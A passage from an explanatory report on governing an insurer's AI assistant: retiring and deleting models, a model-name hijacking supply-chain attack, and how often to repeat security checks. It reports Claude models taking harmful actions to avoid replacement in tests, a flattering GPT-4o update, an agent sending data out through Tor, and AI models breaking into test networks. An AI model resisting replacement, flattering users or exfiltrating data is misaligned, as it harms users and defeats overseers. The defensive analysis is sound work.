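| Other versions and checkpoints | Delete, unless an open case needs them | Each may contain memorised letters |
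| Search index | Delete | It contains text from the letters, and staff can rebuild it |
| Logs | Keep until their existing deadlines | 90 days, one year and three years |
| Base model | Keep one verified copy as long as the archived weights | An adapter is useless without the exact base model |
| System prompt, settings and test reports | Archive | They explain how the assistant worked and contain little personal data |
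| Source ledger | Archive, with bank details removed after two years | It links letters to model versions |

Storage is cheap, but the insurer has to protect whatever it keeps, so it should keep an item only if the likely need for it justifies that effort. The two-year retention period is a judgement, and a lawsuit would extend it. If another department wants to reuse the old model, perhaps to sort incoming post, the insurer should treat it as a new system and put it through the gates again.

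### Orders to delete models

Regulators can also require a firm to delete models and data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, along with the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system and the models developed with them.

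These orders remove the benefit of breaking the rules, since a firm that deleted only the data could keep what it had built with that data. They also make source records more useful. Suppose the insurer has trained 12 quarterly versions of its model over three years, and a regulator finds that 5,000 of the letters used should never have left the claims archive. If the ledger shows that seven versions used those letters, the insurer can delete only those seven. Without the ledger, it may have to delete all 12.

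### Why Anthropic keeps its old models

Some developers keep old weights on purpose. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement took harmful actions to avoid it when they had no other recourse.
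- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers still have things to learn from old models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and stores the record with the weights. Preserved models don't usually stay in service, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception, Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers.

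*On model weight preservation* concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have committed to preserving model weights. It objects that a developer might one day have to shut down a dangerous model quickly, and that an outsider could then steal the preserved weights or an AI could copy them out. One response is to keep such weights offline and isolated, as laboratories do with smallpox samples.

Offline storage addresses much of the objection, but someone still has to guard the weights. A firm that has signed the EU's code of practice and promises never to delete its unpublished weights has also committed to securing them permanently. The benefits to research probably justify that for an ordinary model. An exception for models too dangerous to keep would make the promise more credible. The insurer has little reason to copy the policy, because its weights may contain claimants' details and few researchers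 would need the weights.

### Proving deletion

For each item on the asset list, the records manager should note what it was, where it was, who deleted it, when and how. For physical media, the main entries in NIST's model certificate include the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the method and technique used, according to Blancco, which sells erasure software.

Blancco also explains that the 2025 guidance distinguishes verification, which confirms that the erase operation finished, from validation, which confirms that the data are gone. At the insurer, a log entry showing that the key no longer exists is verification. To validate the deletion, someone outside the records team could pick five old backups and check that the training folder can't be opened in any of them.

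Restoring a backup can also bring back deleted files. If the insurer deletes the search index in March and restores a server in April from a February backup, the index returns. The records manager should keep the list of deleted items until the last backup containing them has expired, and check every restored machine against it.

Deletion by the cloud provider is harder to prove because the insurer can't inspect the provider's disks. The insurer can ask for written confirmation that the storage and its copies are gone, but that would be another promise, like Fireworks' promise to keep no data. Destroying an encryption key that only the insurer held is stronger evidence. No one can prove that every copy of published weights is gone.

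### When someone re-registers a model's name

When an outside publisher retires a model, systems that still use it can be at risk. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that after an author deletes an account, someone else can register the account name. An attacker can then upload a malicious model under the old name, and any program that fetches the model by name will download the malicious version. SecurityWeek adds that attackers can claim the names of models whose owners have moved to a new account.

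Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that the method let attackers run code on Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms. Its paper, *Model Namespace Reuse*, also reports thousands of vulnerable open-source projects. Unit 42 informed Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, but warns that anyone who fetches models by name alone is still at risk.

Suppose the publisher of the insurer's base model closes its account, but a forgotten script still downloads the model by name before each quarterly retraining. After 11 successful downloads, the script fetches an attacker's file published under the same name, and the file runs code on the machine that holds the claim letters.

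The insurer can prevent this by loading the base model only from its own verified copy. If a script has to use the public site, it should request an exact revision by its identifier and check the file hashes, so that it stops with an error if an impostor has replaced the files. Engineers should also search their code for outside model names during step 1, because a retired assistant's scripts often remain in other projects. Publishers can help by keeping the old account registered and leaving a notice where the files used to be.

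## Why one-time checks fail, and how often to repeat each control

The script that fetches the insurer's base model by name runs safely 11 times before it downloads an attacker's file. An engineer who inspected it after the fifth run would have been right to approve it. That approval expired when a stranger registered the publisher's old account name, even though the insurer had changed nothing. Most security checks can expire this way, because the model, its inputs, the system around it or the attackers change after the check.

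### The model changes

Fine-tuning can undo safeguards that have already been tested. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Common training sets with no harmful content also weakened its refusals, though less. The publisher's safety results may therefore not hold after the insurer fine-tunes the model on its claim letters, even though the letters are harmless.

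A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable, for example fuelling users' anger or urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* explains that testers had concentrated on tone and style and had not been explicitly told to look for this kind of flattery. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users liked it in trials against the old version, and OpenAI released it. Repeating the same tests would not have caught the flattery. Users found it after release, which is an argument for monitoring as well as retesting.

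By then, Willison (2025) notes, ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a less certain example. An early version completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version under the same name completed it in 6. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least that much better by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had passed.

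An old result can also be too pessimistic. In one set of OpenAI's tests for cyber misuse, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI tested Astra both on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and with its latest automated attackers. After an update, the insurer should likewise test with both its 500 known injections and some new attacks.

### The inputs change

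Suppose the assistant handles 94% of the original kinds of letter correctly, but only 75% of letters about flooded cellars. Once those make up 15% of the post, its overall accuracy is:

0.85 × 94% + 0.15 × 75% ≈ 91%

That is below the release threshold, but the 2,000 original test letters would still give a score of 94%.

Test questions for the most capable models also go out of date. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original version of ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new questions may be harder, or the model may have seen the older flaws in training. Either way, its score on the old questions poorly predicted its score on the new ones.

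Each quarter, the insurer could replace 200 of its 2,000 test letters with recent ones and report the score on the new letters separately. It could still use the remaining letters to compare the model with earlier versions. ETSI also requires firms to repeat their checks on data and inputs when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.

### The surrounding system changes

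A clean vulnerability scan covers only the flaws known on that day. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that major suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of many servers' operating systems, fixed more than a thousand in October 2026. A September scan of the insurer's rented machines would have missed any of those flaws that were still unknown. Installing the fixes also changes the software.

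Settings also go wrong over time, even at organisations that specialise in security. In a two-week exercise, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used AI models to search a staging copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes. AISI says the staff found and fixed several real issues.

### Attackers improve

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's report on the test. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

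AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models started with network access but no log-in details for the company's domains, and had to obtain the research domain administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

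The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the test set-up.
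- The computers lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Unlike most companies' networks, this one was also small, with no real users or cloud log-in services. The result doesn't show that these models could break into the insurer, where a security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. But a penetration test from the spring is now weak evidence, because an attacker may have much better tools than the testers had. The router fault also shows that a misconfiguration can get through even after experts have reviewed a network's design.

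Risk assessments can become outdated just as quickly. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks had not yet risen in line with the record number of software patches. On 24 November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and had said the attackers were using no new weaknesses. The insurer should therefore start by checking patches, exposed credentials and access lists more often.

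### How long a fault goes unseen

Suppose a fault is equally likely to appear on any day and somebody checks for it every T days. The fault can go unseen for anywhere from almost no time to almost T days, depending on how soon the next check comes, so the average is T/2 days.

If each check finds the fault with probability p, there will be 1/p − 1 unsuccessful checks on average before one finds it, and each adds T days:

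average days unseen = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Time between checks | Finds every fault | Finds half | Finds one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days unseen | 10.5 | 67 |
| 30 days | 15 | 45 | 285 |
| 90 days | 45 | 135 | 855 |
| 365 days | 183 | 548 | 3,468 |

A weekly check that finds half of all faults is therefore better than a perfect monthly one. But a yearly check that finds one fault in ten would take more than nine years on average to find a given fault, much longer than the assistant is likely to be in service.

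### The cheapest interval

Frequent checks cost money, and infrequent ones let losses build up. Let c be the cost of one check, f the average number of new faults a day and L the loss for each day that a fault goes unseen. If checks never miss, the average cost per day is:

c/T + fLT/2

As T grows, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

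T = √(2c/(fL))

For example, suppose a check costs $2,000, two faults appear a year, and each fault costs $5,000 for every day it goes undetected. Then f is 2/365, and the best interval between checks is about 12 days.

| Time between checks | Checks per year | Losses per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $730,000 | $5,000 | $735,000 |
| 6 days | $122,000 | $30,000 | $152,000 |
| 12 days | $61,000 | $60,000 | $121,000 |
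| 24 days | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | $8,000 | $450,000 | $458,000 |
| 365 days | $2,000 | $1,825,000 | $1,827,000 |

Checking at half or double the best interval adds only about 25% to the total cost. A rough estimate of the number of faults is therefore good enough, because a fourfold error in it halves or doubles the interval. However, checking once a year costs 15 times as much as checking every 12 days.

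If a check finds a fault with probability p, the best interval is √(c/(fL(1/p − 1/2))). In the same example, a check that finds only half of the faults should run about every seven days. But improving the check may be better than repeating it more often. A perfect check would be worth using at up to $6,000 per run, three times the cost of the one that finds half.

### What the formula assumes

The formula is a simplification. It assumes that:

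- faults appear at a steady rate, and nobody finds them by other means
- each day a fault goes unseen costs the same amount
- staff fix a fault as soon as they find it
- each check has the same chance of finding a fault, whatever earlier checks missed

The last assumption often fails. If the injection test doesn't include the fraudster's odd phrase, p is zero for that fault, so running the test more often, say weekly instead of yearly, won't reveal it.

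Attackers may also know the schedule. If they always attack just after a check, a fault goes unseen for T days instead of T/2, and the best interval in the example falls from 12 days to between eight and nine. They might also finish and remove their traces before the next check. Unannounced checks make attacks harder to time, and the scanning control that NIST adapts in its draft overlay allows random timing.

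The formula is also wrong for damage that happens all at once. If a thief copies the letters in an hour, finding the theft sooner may help the insurer warn claimants, but it won't undo the theft.

### Intervals for four of the insurer's controls

The table uses the formula for checks that never miss. All the costs and rates are invented.

| Check | Cost | Faults a year | Loss per unseen day | Best interval |
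|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare weights and settings with the approved versions | $1 | 0.1 | $5,000 | About a day |
| Scan for vulnerabilities and review the results | $200 | 24 | $100 | About a week |
| Review who has access | $600 | 12 | $20 | About six weeks |
| Have outside testers try 1,000 new injections | $10,000 | 2 | $500 | About 12 weeks |

Based on these figures, two entries in the insurer's matrix need changing. The insurer compares weights and settings at every start-up and weekly, but the comparison is automatic and uses almost no resources, so it should run daily. The insurer reviews access every quarter, about half the frequency the formula gives. The injection test fits well with quarterly retraining, since each new version has to pass it anyway.

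### Triggers and grades of change

Scheduled checks can leave a new fault undetected for weeks, even when everyone knows that something has changed. A check triggered by the change avoids this delay. Scheduled checks are still necessary for changes that nobody notices, such as a supplier's unannounced update.

NIST's draft uses both for vulnerability scans. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, retesting after a major update, and it doesn't define "major". It separately requires developers to test all models they release to operators or users, so the weaker wording probably matters most for updates that a developer doesn't count as a new release.

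Firms need their own definitions. A change's size is a poor guide, because one new sentence in the system prompt may affect every answer, while moving the service to a larger disk may affect none. The insurer could instead grade changes by what they can affect:

| Grade | Examples | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1: nothing the model reads, computes or can do | New page colours, a larger disk | Hash comparison, 200 fixed letters |
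| 2: software or settings around the model | New filter threshold, edited prompt, updated library | Grade 1 checks, 500 known injections, a scan of the changed part |
| 3: the model, its tools or its users | Retrained weights, access to e-mail, a new department | All release tests, including new injections |
| 4: the purpose or the base model | Pricing policies, another publisher's model | All gates from preparation onwards, and a legal review |

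The person making a change shouldn't be the only one to grade it, because a lower grade means less work for them. If two people disagree on the grade, the higher one should apply. Test results can also raise a grade. For example, if a new library changes the assistant's advice on more than ten of the 200 fixed letters, the team should treat the update as grade 3.

The risk from small changes also adds up. If each grade 2 change has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that the shorter tests miss, ten changes have an 18% chance of introducing at least one. The insurer could therefore run all the release tests after every tenth grade 2 change, even if each change looked harmless.

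Some triggers come from outside the firm, such as a newly published attack, a supplier's warning or a change in the law. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its response to the Zero Energy result, the NCSC describes AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". Such a warning should prompt the insurer to review its network tests, even though none of its own systems have changed.

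### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a third approach for medical devices. A manufacturer can describe future changes when it first applies for approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
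- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan with the application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one, but it still has to validate them as the plan describes.

The insurer could use the same structure internally for its quarterly retraining, even if the assistant isn't high-risk under EU law. The service manager could then approve any version that met the plan's conditions without calling a meeting of senior managers.

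This saves time, but the plan's thresholds must be set carefully. If the plan lets each version be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the previous one, accuracy could fall by four points in two years even though every update passed. A fixed minimum of 94% prevents this.

The plan can also become outdated. The tests in a plan written in early 2026 would not cover attacks discovered that autumn. The insurer could require a new review each year and suspend the plan if a serious incident occurs or a new kind of attack succeeds.

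### What an audit proves

Audit documents cover different lengths of time. A SOC 2 Type I report, a common American format for service companies, describes whether controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report also examines whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. It shows the firm's management system met the standard when audited, but doesn't prove a particular model is secure today.

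Bregkou lists Level 1 of the CSA's STAR for AI programme as self-assessment and Level 2 as outside certification. A customer should find out which level a supplier has, and which systems and dates the assessment covered. For example, a Type II report for January to June does not cover a model released in August.

Even an audit report that covers a whole period usually relies on samples. Suppose nobody read the insurer's filter alerts on ten of the year's 250 working days. An auditor who picks 25 days at random has a 34% chance of missing all ten. The auditor could reduce this risk by getting a list of the year's reviews from the logging software and looking for missing days.

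The Cloud Security Alliance's yearly assessment (control A&A-02) would leave long gaps without the assessment triggered by changes (A&A-03). If auditors visited the insurer in January, it could release new versions in April, July and October before they returned.

A&A-03 closes those gaps only if the firm's policy names triggers such as updates, retraining and new uses, so auditors look for them. The insurer could ask for an independent assessment of every grade 4 change and of any grade 3 change that adds a tool. For routine retraining, the release tests and a yearly audit are probably enough, and an independent audit of every prompt edit would waste money.

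### The case against constant checking

Cost is an obvious objection to frequent checks. In the earlier example, daily checks cost six times as much as checks every 12 days and prevented only a small additional loss. Staff who spend their time repeating a test also have less time to fix what it finds.

More checks also produce more alarms, and staff start to skim them when most are false, as with the insurer's 178 a day. Monitoring creates its own risks, because the software needs access to sensitive systems and its logs may contain personal data or passwords. Cursor's stored logs made the Fireworks breach worse for this reason.

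Perhaps the most serious objection is that automated evidence can look much stronger than it is. An hourly check creates 8,760 records a year. If the program examines the wrong folder, every record will show a pass, whether or not the control works. An auditor may still find those records more convincing than four careful tests.

A monitoring team doesn't guarantee detection either. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised attacks by the US cyber security agency on two organisations that run essential services. The attackers gained extensive control of both networks, but only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

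These are good reasons to be selective, but not to go back to one-time checks. Some incidents develop too fast for periodic checks. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes. A yearly check would have found the problem after six months on average, if any traces remained.

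The insurer can answer the objection about weak evidence by testing the checks. Once a quarter, someone could make a harmless unauthorised change to a setting on the live server and measure how long a person takes to respond. If nobody responds, the thousands of passes in the log are very weak evidence. An auditor learns more from one such exercise than from another month of automatic records.

Checks may also get cheaper. AISI's search of its own platform shows that AI models can already help find configuration faults. If automation cut the cost of the $2,000 check to $20, the best interval would fall from 12 days to a little over one. However, in Martin's September article, an NCSC official warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A mistake by an automated defender could disrupt a live service, for example. AISI avoided that problem by searching a staging copy,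 and the insurer could do the same.

It makes sense to run reliable checks that need few resources all the time, use the formula to set intervals for those that need more, and drop any check that never leads to action and fails to find planted faults.

### Steps that still need a gate

A step that can't be undone needs a check beforehand, because even good monitoring comes too late to prevent the harm.

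| Step | Why it can't be undone | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an outside model file | Malicious code may run immediately | File format, hash and signature |
| Sending claim letters to a supplier | The insurer can't prove that every copy is gone | Data owner's approval, masking, contract |
| Letting the assistant make payments | The money may be impossible to recover | Injection tests with the tool connected, payment limits |
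| Publishing model weights | Anyone may keep a copy | Tests for leaks, planted behaviour and dangerous capabilities |
| Deleting records or encryption keys | No copy may remain | Open complaints, legal duties, incident files |

The value of such a check is easy to estimate. If q is the chance that a serious fault is present, p the chance that the check finds it and D the damage it would cause, the check is worth its cost when:

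c < q × p × D

With a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $3 million, a check that finds 80% of such faults is worth up to $48,000. This formula doesn't contain T, unlike the interval formula, because the loss doesn't depend on how soon someone checks afterwards.

Many releases need both a gate and later checks. NIST doesn't expect firms to deploy a model that fails their own quality metrics, and its guidance suggests periodic reviews against the same metrics. The insurer therefore uses the 94% accuracy threshold to decide whether to launch the assistant, and later to help decide whether to keep it running.

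A gate result should also have an expiry date. Suppose the assistant passes its tests in April, but a contract dispute delays the launch until December. The signed report is still genuine, but it doesn't cover the new attacks, software flaws and letters that have appeared since April. The insurer could accept the full test results for 60 days and compare the hashes again on launch day. After 60 days, the testers would have to repeat the tests, even if the model hasn't changed.
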